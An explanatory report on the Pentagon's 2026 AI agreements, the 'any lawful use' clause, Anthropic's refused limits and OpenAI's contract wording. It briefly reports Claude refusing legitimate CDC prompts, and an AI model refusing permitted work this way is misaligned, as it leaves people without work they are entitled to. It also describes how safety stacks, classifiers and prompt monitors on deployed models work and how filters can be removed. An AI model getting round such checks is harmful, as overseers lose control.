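# The "any lawful operational use" terms in the Pentagon's May 2026 AI agreements

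## What the Pentagon announced on 1 May 2026

On 1 May 2026 the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, announced that seven technology companies had agreed to put their artificial intelligence systems on its classified networks. The companies were SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. A few hours later the office of the Pentagon's chief technology officer posted on X that Oracle had joined them, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The current version of the press release, the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, lists all eight companies, so news stories about seven companies and stories about eight describe the same event.

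The eight companies do different things. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX (which owns Elon Musk's AI company, xAI) build their own large AI models and keep the inner workings private. Nvidia, the chipmaker, also develops open models, which outside developers can inspect and adapt. Reflection is a startup that specialises in open models but had not yet released one. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Oracle run the cloud computing on which other companies' models operate, though Microsoft also has its own AI tools. *Pentagon makes deals with AI companies to expand classified work*, a New York Times article republished under that title by the Miami Herald, judged the cloud deals less significant than the earlier ones with OpenAI and Google, because the agreements with model makers will determine how the Pentagon uses AI in war.

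The Pentagon said the systems would "streamline data synthesis, elevate situational understanding, and augment warfighter decision-making", and would serve warfighting, intelligence and office work. The New York Times article was more specific, saying the systems could draw up lists of targets for commanders to consider and search huge stores of data for intelligence. The Pentagon also wanted several suppliers so that it would not depend on one.

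The release contains no contract text, sums of money, model names or deployment dates. It also uses the word "agreements" loosely, since a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies were already on contract while others were still finalising details. The Wall Street Journal, in an article republished by To Vima as *Top AI companies agree to Pentagon deals for classified work*, counted only six completed deals and reported that Amazon was still in talks. Reflection's spokeswoman called its deal a "shared understanding" and "a first step", which suggests the company may not have signed a contract yet.

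Anthropic, whose Claude models had been the first on the Pentagon's classified networks, was missing from the agreements because it had refused to let the military use its models for any lawful purpose without exceptions for mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security systems, and Anthropic sued. The Pentagon had never before made this finding against an American firm, according to Noury (2026), in *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals*.

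### "Lawful operational use" and "any lawful use"

According to the release, the companies will deploy the systems "for lawful operational use". This phrase, which concerns what the Pentagon may do with the systems, does not include the word "any". "Any lawful use" comes from a strategy memo that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January, in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. That deadline was in early July, two months after the 1 May announcement, so the order alone cannot prove that any particular agreement contained the clause.

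Other versions of the phrase appeared on the same day. The New York Times, citing the Defense Department, reported that the companies had agreed to "any lawful use". Oracle (2026) wrote "for lawful use" in its press release, without "any" or "operational". OpenAI had earlier published a contract excerpt containing the words "for all lawful purposes", followed by several conditions.

The difference between "lawful operational use" and "any lawful use" could be large. Suppose a contract lets the Pentagon use a model to analyse intelligence but not to steer armed drones. The Pentagon could truthfully describe everything it did under that contract as "lawful operational use". The contract would still fail an "any lawful use" standard, because some of the drone missions it forbids might be legal. The release's wording therefore leaves room for supplier limits that "any lawful use" would rule out.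 A smaller uncertainty is whether "operational" confines the permission to military operations or just means everyday working use. The release doesn't define the term.

There are also decent reasons to think the difference is only stylistic. A press release is not binding, the January memo had already made "any lawful use" the Pentagon's policy, and the Pentagon apparently described the deals to reporters in those terms. The release also ends with praise for developers who "enable the full and effective use of their capabilities" in support of military missions, which would be odd if suppliers had kept a list of exceptions.

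Lauren Kahn, an analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former Pentagon policy adviser, saw the wording as a response to public worry. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) quotes her as saying that the announcement "smartly highlights upfront" that the use will be lawful. On that reading, the phrase was meant to reassure the public and does not signal a contractual concession. Some readers have added "all" to the phrase themselves. In a July letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) described the contracts as allowing all "lawful operational use", with the "all" outside the quotation marks.

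### The classified networks

The Pentagon's Impact Levels rank cloud computing systems by how sensitive their data are and how much harm a breach would do. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) runs much of the Pentagon's information technology. Its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) sets out four levels: 2, 4, 5 and 6. Level 2 is for public information and other low-sensitivity material. Levels 4 and 5 are for sensitive but unclassified data. GenAI.mil, the AI platform that more than 1.3 million Pentagon staff had used by May, operates at Level 5.

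Level 6 is for classified information up to secret. According to Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)*, a Level 6 cloud needs its own machines, physically separate from those that serve the public, and connects only to SIPRNet, the military's network for secret data.

DISA's guide does not define Level 7 and excludes all work above secret. Breaking Defense called it "a semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems, and DefenseScoop described it as the level for top secret data. Martin (2026), in Deutsche Welle's *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, wrote that Levels 6 and 7 both stop at secret. That is probably an error, since Level 6 already reaches secret and a seventh level with the same ceiling would have no purpose. Oracle's list of its government services supports the more common account that Level 7 is above secret. The list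 places "Top Secret" and "Special Access Programs" after Level 6 and does not mention a Level 7.

Even with an agreement, a model needs authorisation before it can run on these networks. At Level 6, DISA first checks the cloud service and grants a provisional authorisation. The official responsible for each military system must then accept the remaining risk and permit it to operate. DefenseScoop could not establish whether all eight companies had the necessary authorisations on 1 May, although Breaking Defense wrote that the Pentagon had approved their systems for both levels.

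The closed network also makes it harder for suppliers to monitor how their AI is used. A company that sells AI over the internet can look for misuse from its own offices, but on SIPRNet it needs people with security clearances or monitoring software that runs inside the network. A supplier without either would have to rely on the Pentagon's account of how its model was used.

### Where a limit on use can sit

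A usage policy is a company's published rules on what customers may not do with its AI. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, explains in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) that such a policy is the normal starting point when an agency buys software commercially. The government gets the same terms as other customers. It can ask for wider rights, but the company has to agree and often wants something in return.

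The Pentagon and a company can also negotiate their own terms, which then replace the company's published usage policy. The Pentagon made its July 2025 deals with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, worth up to $200 million each, as "other transactions". These are agreements for research and prototypes that fall outside the main federal purchasing rules, so the parties set the terms themselves. A company can use that freedom to turn its usage policy into binding exceptions, or the Pentagon can use it to obtain an "any lawful use" clause. A company's published policy is therefore poor evidence of what a military customer may do.

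A limit on military use can sit in three places: the contract, the software or the law.

The parties can agree in the contract that the Pentagon will not use a model for a certain purpose, even a legal one. But Tillipman (2026) argues in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that the government decides in the moment what the terms permit, and the company can usually object only afterwards, in a dispute that may take months or years. Other transaction agreements do not include the standard federal procedure for contract disputes unless the parties write one in. The company may have a right to terminate, but it would be withdrawing its product after the use it objected to had already happened.

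Some clauses merely repeat existing law. They do not narrow what the Pentagon may do, but they have some value because they make an illegal use a breach of contract too. This gives the company a complaint of its own, whereas it would otherwise have little standing to defend other people's constitutional rights.

A company can limit how its model is used with a safety stack, made up of filters, classifiers (programs that flag forbidden requests) and trained refusals. OpenAI wrote in *Our agreement with the Department of War* that it would supply its models only through the cloud and would run the safety stack itself. Such a system can stop a forbidden use before it happens, and Tillipman thinks it may be the most meaningful protection available. But she found no public contract language that settles whether the company's control of its software or the Pentagon's right to use the product prevails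 if the safety stack blocks something lawful.

The Pentagon fairly clearly prefers models with few restrictions. Hegseth's memo called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", and Tillipman reads this as covering built-in refusals as well as contract terms. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026, The Intercept) reported from released documents that the military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". If the Pentagon runs an open model on its own machines, it can also change or remove the model's filters.

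The Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act bind the government regardless of a contract's terms. But officials make the first judgement about what these laws permit, often in secret, and Congress can change the statutes. Directive 3000.09, one of the rules people cite most often in this dispute, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It is Pentagon policy rather than a statute, so the Pentagon can rewrite it.

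An "any lawful use" clause removes the company's own prohibitions from the contract and gives the Pentagon an argument against those built into the software. The law still applies and becomes the main limit on how the Pentagon uses the AI. The exact terms therefore matter a great deal, but few of them are public.

### How strong the evidence is

Contract text is the best evidence, but little of it is available. In September 2026 The Intercept published more than 400 pages, obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit, on the July 2025 deals and their later amendments. Many of the pages are heavily redacted. Biddle (2026) reports in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that only one of the contracts, OpenAI's, reflects deployment on classified networks. OpenAI has also published an excerpt of its contract, but it chose which clauses to show. Those it left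 out, such as any on termination or disputes, could change the effect of the published ones.

The January memo and the May release are reliable evidence of what the Pentagon wanted and chose to announce, but much weaker evidence of what a given company signed.

A company has good reason to advertise the safeguards it won, so its admission that it gave something up deserves more trust than a claim that it made no concessions. Some company statements are useful because they are easy to check, such as OpenAI's confirmation on 1 May that its agreement was the one it had announced in early March (Finley and O'Brien, 2026, *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI*, Associated Press). Google declined to answer questions about safeguards.

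The Washington Post reviewed part of what it called "the new agreement" for an article that The Philadelphia Inquirer published as *Top AI companies agree to work with Pentagon on secret data* (2026). In that part, the Pentagon agreed to follow an existing policy on human oversight of weapons and to obey the laws against unauthorised domestic surveillance. The article does not name the company involved.

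Finley and O'Brien relied on one unnamed person, who described similar language in one unnamed company's agreement on human oversight of missions in which AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously, and on respect for constitutional rights. Both reports may well concern the same document, so they can't safely be counted as two confirmations. The New York Times, citing people briefed on the negotiations, went somewhat further and reported that at least some companies had obtained safeguards similar to those Anthropic sought.

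Inference is the weakest basis and is easily mistaken for fact. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* said the other seven companies had "presumably accepted the same usage terms as OpenAI". That guess is reasonable because the Pentagon wanted a single standard, but two months later Warren was still asking Hegseth whether the terms were identical for all eight.

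## January and February 2026: the Pentagon's standard clause and the limits Anthropic demanded

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO (2025), announced the agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Each had a ceiling of $200 million, but the Pentagon had not promised to pay that much. The office wanted the companies to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which an AI system carries out a task over many steps, for use in warfighting, intelligence and business systems.

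Anthropic's agreement ran for two years, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The work was at an early stage. In the *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) that opened its lawsuit over the supply chain risk designation, Anthropic said it had agreed to identify and develop uses for its Claude models and eventually to design a prototype service for the Pentagon.

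Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon's everyday use was through Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, on the platforms of partner companies such as the defence software firm Palantir. Those partners had to accept a Pentagon version of Anthropic's usage policy. By January 2026 this version was looser than the policy for commercial customers and allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. But it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The District Court relied on sworn statements by Anthropic for this account, and the government did not dispute them.

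Accounts differ on whether Anthropic could enforce those two prohibitions. *A Tale of Three Contracts*, by the blogger thezvi, drew partly on private sources and described classifiers that could refuse requests and Anthropic engineers who could monitor queries. The court found instead that Claude Gov had a limited monitor, which gave each prompt a risk score but could not intervene, and that Anthropic could not see the scores or the Pentagon's prompts. The court's account is better evidence because it rests on sworn statements that the other side had strong reason to challenge. Claude Gov could presumably still refuse some requests because of its training, though Anthropic had made it less likely to refuse than the civilian model. Anthropic therefore had to rely mostly on the Pentagon to observe the two limits.

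The Pentagon had apparently been content with this arrangement. While the limits were in force, the Pentagon's security agency gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

### The January memo

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began negotiating over putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told the company to remove all its usage restrictions and let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Later that year it extended the demand to every current and future deployment of Claude. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth made the demand a standard for all suppliers.

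Most of Hegseth's six-page memo is about speed. He wanted new models in military hands within 30 days of their public release, and he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Alignment is the effort to make an AI system behave as its developers and users intend.) The order on suppliers' usage policies comes near the end, in a passage that rejects "utopian idealism" in favour of "hard-nosed realism". The Department of War rules out models with ideological "tuning", then gives the under secretary for acquisition until 8 July to put the "any lawful use" language into contracts.

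The memo does not include sample wording for the clause. Hegseth did not explain who would decide disputes over whether a use was lawful, or whether officials had to reopen existing contracts. The Pentagon was already trying to reopen its contract with Anthropic.

Two other orders in the memo affect how much protection the clause leaves. Hegseth told the CDAO to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the memo, and he created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by statute. Directive 3000.09 is not set by statute, so the board could in principle waive it, though Hegseth did not mention the directive.

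### What Anthropic's two limits covered

Anthropic's wording of its limits varied slightly between documents. In its complaint, the company described them as "lethal autonomous warfare" and "surveillance of Americans en masse". Dario Amodei, its chief executive, called them fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance in a public statement on 26 February. Most of the exact contract language Anthropic proposed is not public, so these descriptions are the best guide to what it wanted.

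*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) has the clearest definition of the weapons limit. It describes fully autonomous weapons as systems that choose and attack targets with no person involved at any point. On this definition, a drone that finds a target and waits for a person to approve the attack is not fully autonomous. The limit would also allow software that lists targets for a commander, since the commander still decides whether to strike. Amodei called partly autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine "vital to the defense of democracy", and said the military already used Claude for operational planning, intelligence analysis and cyber operations, among other things. NBC News reported on 25 February that Anthropic would allow missile defence too.

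Amodei said the weapons limit was needed because the models were not reliable enough. Anthropic explained in its complaint that a language model samples its answers from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can give two different results, and that the model can produce false statements that sound confident. The company had neither trained nor tested Claude to conduct lethal warfare without human oversight. Amodei accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, so the limit was open to revision if the technology and the safeguards around it improved. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models more reliable, and that the Pentagon had not accepted.

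The surveillance limit left the Pentagon free to use Claude for lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence. Counterintelligence can involve Americans, for example when investigators suspect someone of spying for another country, so Anthropic evidently accepted some uses of Claude on Americans' data. It objected to such use on a mass scale, but its public statements gave no threshold. It also alternated between "domestic" surveillance and surveillance "of Americans". The first term covers a foreign student in Ohio but perhaps not an American living in Berlin, while the second covers the American but perhaps not the student. thezvi pointed out that domestic mass surveillance is not a standard term in American law, so a court would have had no settled meaning to resolve these ambiguities.

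Amodei's main reason for this limit was a gap in the law. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. One such record may reveal little, but AI can automatically combine scattered records into a full picture of a person's life, and do so for a huge number of people. Amodei argued that such surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up with what AI can do.

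Anthropic also told the Pentagon that Claude might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". This risk of error was a secondary concern, because a more accurate model would make the surveillance Amodei described more effective. Better technology might have removed Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons, but its objection to surveillance would have remained until Congress or the courts changed the rules.

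This puts the surveillance limit in direct conflict with an "any lawful use" clause, which would have permitted something Anthropic believed was legal but wanted to forbid. A contract could include both only if one was an exception to the other.

### The argument over who decides

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, led the negotiations. He argued that the government, not individual technology firms, should have the final say over how the military uses AI, according to a person who spoke to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The case for this view is that voters elect the president and Congress, who make the law and can change it, but did not elect Amodei. A company that forbids something the law allows is therefore in effect making military policy without a mandate. Fortune (2026) quoted Michael as saying that a company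 that sells AI to the Department of War has to let it do "Department of War things".

The Pentagon wanted authority over safety as well as legality. According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the department's position was that it, not a private company, must decide what its AI tools can safely do. There is a reasonable case for this, because the military knows the conditions in which it will use a model and tests each new version of Claude with its cloud providers before approving it for operations. Anthropic knows how its model behaves in general but may know little about a classified mission.

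Anthropic agreed with more of the Pentagon's position than the public quarrel suggested. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that the company had never objected to a particular operation. He distinguished those decisions from Anthropic's choice of what to sell. He said the Pentagon could go elsewhere if it wanted a supplier without Anthropic's limits, and that Anthropic would help it switch.

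I think that answer is strong in an ordinary market, but it was weaker in February 2026.

Claude was then reportedly the only frontier model (one of the most advanced available) on the Pentagon's classified systems, so until a rival was ready there, the military could not use a frontier model on those systems for anything Anthropic refused to allow.

Michael's second argument, that a supplier could interfere with an operation under way, grew out of the January raid in which American forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Afterwards someone at Anthropic asked Palantir whether, or how, the military had used Claude. Anthropic called the question routine, but Michael told the All-In podcast that it had alarmed him. According to Fortune (2026), he recalled thinking "What if this software went down, some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened" in the next such fight. In an interview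 with Pirate Wires he called the episode the "trigger point" in the talks and alleged that Anthropic had implied it could halt an operation it disliked.

There is little evidence for this fear. The District Court found that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and that a deployed model does not change on its own. The government offered nothing to rebut this. The record also does not show whether the executive who spoke to Palantir was asking about Claude's performance, the legality of the raid or something else. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to how the department had used Claude.

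A refusal by the model itself is a more realistic worry. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the commercial model, not Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. The episode shows that a model's training can unintentionally interfere with legitimate government work. Removing two prohibitions from a contract would not have prevented these refusals, because they came from the software.

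Michael had better grounds for complaint about an exchange in December 2025. He said in a court declaration that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two limits. Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, reported that in early December Michael asked Amodei about a hypothetical hypersonic missile attack on the United States, and that the answer outraged him. The two accounts may well describe the same conversation.

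Anthropic probably saw the phone call as a concession, since it offered a way around a prohibition. Michael saw it as an "approval role" in military decisions. He had a point, at least about uses the two limits covered, because a commander who must call a company for permission during an attack does not have the final say. But the limits covered a small part of what the military did with Claude, and the District Court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

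Pentagon officials also argued that the limits were unnecessary because the uses Anthropic feared were already illegal or against the department's own policy. Anthropic replied that buying data about Americans in bulk was not clearly illegal, which was why Amodei had used it as his example. It also said the rules on autonomous weapons were largely Pentagon policy, which the department could change. Hegseth had just ordered a revision of the department's AI guidance.

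The Pentagon may have refused to rule out either use in the contract because it wanted to keep some of these uses available, or because it feared arguments over definitions. Suppose an intelligence office runs a lawful programme that analyses purchased phone locations. If the contract banned "mass domestic surveillance", Anthropic could claim that the programme was a breach, even if government lawyers had approved it. The company would have no such claim under an "any lawful use" clause. The account of the final talks gives some support to the first explanation.

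### The wording the two sides traded

Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft clauses from 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026. Anthropic was the first to compromise on most points, agreeing to give up nearly all its usage restrictions and keep only the two limits. On 15 January, Amodei sent a detailed explanation of his proposed guardrails. He said they came from the company's knowledge of how its models fail, not from a wish to second-guess the military.

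Michael replied during the exchange that the guardrails were "just not workable", according to The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026). He also wrote that the Pentagon made no distinction between defensive and offensive weapons. This suggests that Anthropic had offered to apply looser limits to defensive systems, perhaps to deal with the missile problem, and that Michael refused. He offered the company "one more chance to align on core principles".

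The Guardian and ProPublica reported that Michael had held stock in xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors. That does not make his arguments wrong, but it is a reason to trust the emails more than his later recollections of them.

According to Michael, the Pentagon was willing to affirm that it would ensure "appropriate human oversight" and keep the ability to override or disable the AI system "as appropriate". Anthropic's lawyers thought the last two words would let the Pentagon avoid the commitment, according to thezvi. In thezvi's example, the Pentagon could decide that an override switch was inappropriate because an enemy might find a way to use it. It could then field a weapon that nobody could switch off and still comply with the contract.

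The same blogger reported that both sides made further concessions in the last days. Anthropic offered to let the Pentagon use Claude on material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, provided the company did not have to support analysis of large amounts of third-party and public data on Americans. The Pentagon was ready to drop most uses of "as appropriate" but insisted on that analysis. thezvi thought the two sides had probably found acceptable wording on weapons by then.

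If this account is right, the talks broke down over commercially acquired data, and the Pentagon's public demand for a pure "any lawful use" clause was stricter than its private position. But the account is second-hand and sympathetic to Anthropic, and thezvi warned that private sources might be mistaken or lying. Amodei's emails partly support the account. He objected to the "all lawful uses" standard, arguing that American law permits domestic surveillance. But on the eve of the deadline he told Michael that the Pentagon's latest draft seemed to "completely remove our redlines", which fits less well with the department having made real concessions.

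According to thezvi, both sides believed that Anthropic would breach an "all lawful use" clause if it built a safety stack to refuse lawful requests. A company that signed the clause could then lose its technical safeguards along with its contractual ones. Tillipman found no public contract language that settles this question, so Anthropic had another reason, largely separate from the two limits, to want its exceptions in writing.

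Public statements by both sides made agreement harder. In January Amodei published an essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democratic governments, and in February he discussed the subject with the New York Times. Hegseth said the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". Michael later accused Anthropic of exploiting the negotiations for public relations, and Amodei complained in the emails about administration officials' public comments.

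The remaining disagreement may have been small. On 4 March, after Hegseth had signed the formal designation, Michael reviewed Anthropic's latest draft with the Pentagon's lawyers and wrote to Amodei, "I think we are very close here." Neither side has published the draft, so it is impossible to tell which of them had changed its position.

### The 27 February deadline

The first threats came through the press in mid-February, when a Pentagon source told Axios that the department was close to cutting ties with Anthropic and calling it a supply chain risk, and would "make sure they pay a price for forcing our hand like this".

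On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy. In Heck's account, which the government did not dispute, the conversation was fairly respectful but ended harshly. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He said other suppliers had never raised them and "would never hold any veto power over" the department. He then gave Anthropic until about 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept "all lawful uses".

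Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would immediately designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other federal agency. Alternatively, the Pentagon might obtain Claude without the restrictions by invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national defence. Another official told reporters that the Pentagon would do both.

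Amodei called the two threats "inherently contradictory" because one implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was essential. Claude could be both, since a military that depends heavily on one supplier has more to fear if that supplier proves unreliable. But it would be odd for the Pentagon to force a company to provide software that it believed the company might sabotage, so the two threats together make more sense as pressure to sign than as an assessment of risk.

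On 26 February, as the deadline approached, Amodei refused, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede" to the demand (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards*). He repeated that the company wanted to keep serving the military with its two limits in place, and would help with a handover if the Pentagon preferred another supplier.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. At 5:14 p.m., minutes after the deadline, Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation that Anthropic would challenge in court. He wrote that the Pentagon must have "full, unrestricted access" to the company's models "for every LAWFUL purpose".

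### How narrow the limits were

Anthropic's limits were narrower than many people thought. The Next Web, for example, wrote that Anthropic had ruled out "domestic surveillance", but the limit covered only mass domestic surveillance. The company also allowed foreign surveillance, and it allowed Claude to support lethal operations as long as people stayed involved.

In March, four human rights organisations filed a brief supporting neither party in Anthropic's lawsuit. They argued that Anthropic's limit on fully autonomous warfare overlooks the danger to civilians from the military's semi-autonomous use of AI, according to the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Human Rights & Tech Justice Organizations Urge Court to Take into Account* (2026).

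During the 2026 war with Iran, a strike hit a school in Minab. Amnesty International described it as an unlawful American attack that killed 156 people, 120 of them children, and Human Rights Watch called for a war crimes investigation. In a June interview with Bloomberg about Claude's reported role in military targeting, Amodei said Anthropic did not know whether the Pentagon had used Claude in connection with the strike. He said that if it had, that use would not have violated the company's red lines.

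Under the terms described above, Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude, so it had no direct way to find out whether Claude had helped to identify the school as a target. Anthropic's weapons limit applied only when no human was involved in selecting and attacking a target. Even if Claude had helped, the limit would not have applied if an officer had approved the strike, however bad the analysis or the decision.

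If Claude makes too many mistakes to choose targets alone, as Anthropic argued, it will also make mistakes when it recommends them to a person. The person can catch those mistakes only with enough time and some independent source of information. An officer who has to review hundreds of recommendations in a day may have neither, so human approval could become a formality. Anthropic's limit set no public standard for how careful the review had to be.

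Amodei had been open about how narrow the limits were. His February statement endorsed partly autonomous weapons, and he never claimed to be keeping Claude out of war. A ban on all targeting support would have been a far larger demand, and the Pentagon had rejected even these limits. Their narrowness also counts against the claim that they endangered troops, and Amodei wrote that, to his knowledge, they had not held back the military's adoption or use of Claude. But because the limits were narrow, a later contract could match both of them and still allow an AI system to help select a target like the school in Minab.

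## February and March 2026: what OpenAI and xAI agreed to

A few hours after Hegseth announced the designation on 27 February, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that OpenAI had reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. According to The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026), he said the agreement ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for any use of force, including by autonomous weapons. These sounded like the two limits that the Pentagon had just broken with Anthropic over. thezvi reported that OpenAI had started negotiating only two days earlier.

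OpenAI published two paragraphs of the contract on 28 February and, after a public backlash, two more sentences on 2 March. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI and the Pentagon had agreed on the new sentences but had not formally signed them. The Intercept later obtained a version of the contract dated 27 February, which is too early to contain the March additions. The evidence that those additions are binding therefore comes from OpenAI itself. In September the company told Biddle that its restrictions were "reflected in our signed agreement", but did not produce the text.

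OpenAI did not say what type of contract it had signed, although its remedies in a dispute depend on the type. The documents Biddle obtained amend OpenAI's 2025 prototype agreement, which a procurement record on HigherGov lists as an other transaction running until June 2027. OpenAI therefore has only whatever dispute procedure it negotiated.

### "All lawful purposes" and the weapons clause

The published text begins by allowing the Pentagon to use OpenAI's system "for all lawful purposes". The word "all" means the Pentagon may do anything legal with the system unless a later clause forbids it. The same sentence requires use to be consistent with the law, with "operational requirements", which the Pentagon sets itself, and with "well-established safety and oversight protocols". Those protocols could limit the Pentagon if they include OpenAI's own, but the excerpt does not define them. Tillipman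 concluded in Washington Technology that the published text gives OpenAI no free-standing right to forbid a lawful use.

The word "lawful" also favours the Pentagon. *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts* (In Re Arkansas), by a former CIA lawyer, points out that a use that is only arguably illegal would not breach such a clause. Courts have decided few national security cases, so few uses are clearly illegal. The lawyer imagines the Pentagon using AI to build a profile of every undocumented immigrant from commercial databases and drone footage. The Fourth Amendment might forbid this, but the question is unsettled enough that OpenAI would struggle to prove a breach.

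Under the weapons clause, the system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons", but this applies only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The prohibition therefore depends on rules outside the contract and only restates them. The main one is Directive 3000.09, which, as The Decoder's *The Pentagon-OpenAI-Anthropic fallout comes down to three words* noted, does not require a person to approve each use of force. The Pentagon could decide that a weapon complies with the directive even though nobody approves its individual attacks. Anthropic's limit would have ruled out a weapon that chose and attacked targets with no person involved, but OpenAI's clause would allow it if Pentagon policy did.

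OpenAI's third red line, which Anthropic had not asked for, ruled out high-stakes automated decisions, such as those in a "social credit" system that scores citizens on their behaviour. The contract applies this limit only to decisions that existing rules already reserve for a human. The blogger drew337494 argued in *Perfectly Transparent* that the Pentagon could still use the AI to identify and track citizens as long as a person approved the final action.

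The paragraph ends by requiring "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" before the Pentagon deploys AI in autonomous or semi-autonomous systems. This requirement restates Directive 3000.09, but it cites the version dated 25 January 2023. OpenAI later relied on such references to make a much broader claim.

### The surveillance clauses

The February text required any handling of private information in intelligence work to comply with the Fourth Amendment, two surveillance and intelligence statutes, an executive order and Pentagon directives. The government already has to obey the Constitution and the statutes, and the former CIA lawyer called the list "window-dressing".

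The text also prohibited "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information as consistent with these authorities". The word "unconstrained" weakens the prohibition most, because the Pentagon could say that any programme with some legal rules attached is constrained. The closing phrase again ties the prohibition to existing law. A final sentence barred domestic law enforcement "except as permitted by" the Posse Comitatus Act, which limits the military's role in policing, and other law, so it prohibited only what was already illegal.

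The word "private" left another gap because, as Axios pointed out, it did not cover location, web browsing or financial data that the Pentagon bought from data brokers. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Fortune (2026) that the government could lawfully buy such data in bulk. Amodei had asked for an exception because of this gap.

OpenAI seems to have misunderstood this point. When someone on X asked whether the contract would let the Pentagon collect or analyse commercial data at scale, Katrina Mulligan, who leads the company's national security work, replied that the Pentagon "has no legal authority to do this". The Intercept showed that this was wrong, since the Defense Intelligence Agency had bought Americans' phone locations without a warrant and its lawyers had approved the practice. If OpenAI's negotiators shared Mulligan's view, they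 would have seen little need for a clause on purchased data.

Altman then approached Emil Michael to rework the contract. According to OpenAI, the new text bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The clause omits the word "mass", so on an ordinary reading it covers surveillance of a single American and is broader than the limit Anthropic wanted. Under the next sentence, the Pentagon understands the limitation to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including through the purchase or use of "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

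Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, said the sentence on purchased data went beyond current law and introduced a needed restriction. His praise carries some weight because he otherwise criticized the deal harshly and co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds. That sentence is the only published clause that clearly seems to restrict something the law allows.

How much the published text restricts depends mainly on the word "surveillance", which it does not define. In comments that thezvi collected, Carson described how a hostile Pentagon lawyer might get round the restriction. The lawyer could use the definition in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which concerns intercepted communications, and conclude that analysing purchased records is not surveillance. "Tracking" and "monitoring" are harder to avoid, but the lawyer could say that both imply watching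 someone over time. On that reading, a single search for people who had visited a mosque in Tulsa and booked a trip to New York would not count as either.

Laperruque (2026) raised a similar problem in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense*. The government has long maintained that surveillance means collecting data, not searching data it already holds. But the new clause mentions the "use" of commercial data as well as its procurement, and OpenAI could argue that this word would be pointless if the clause covered only collection.

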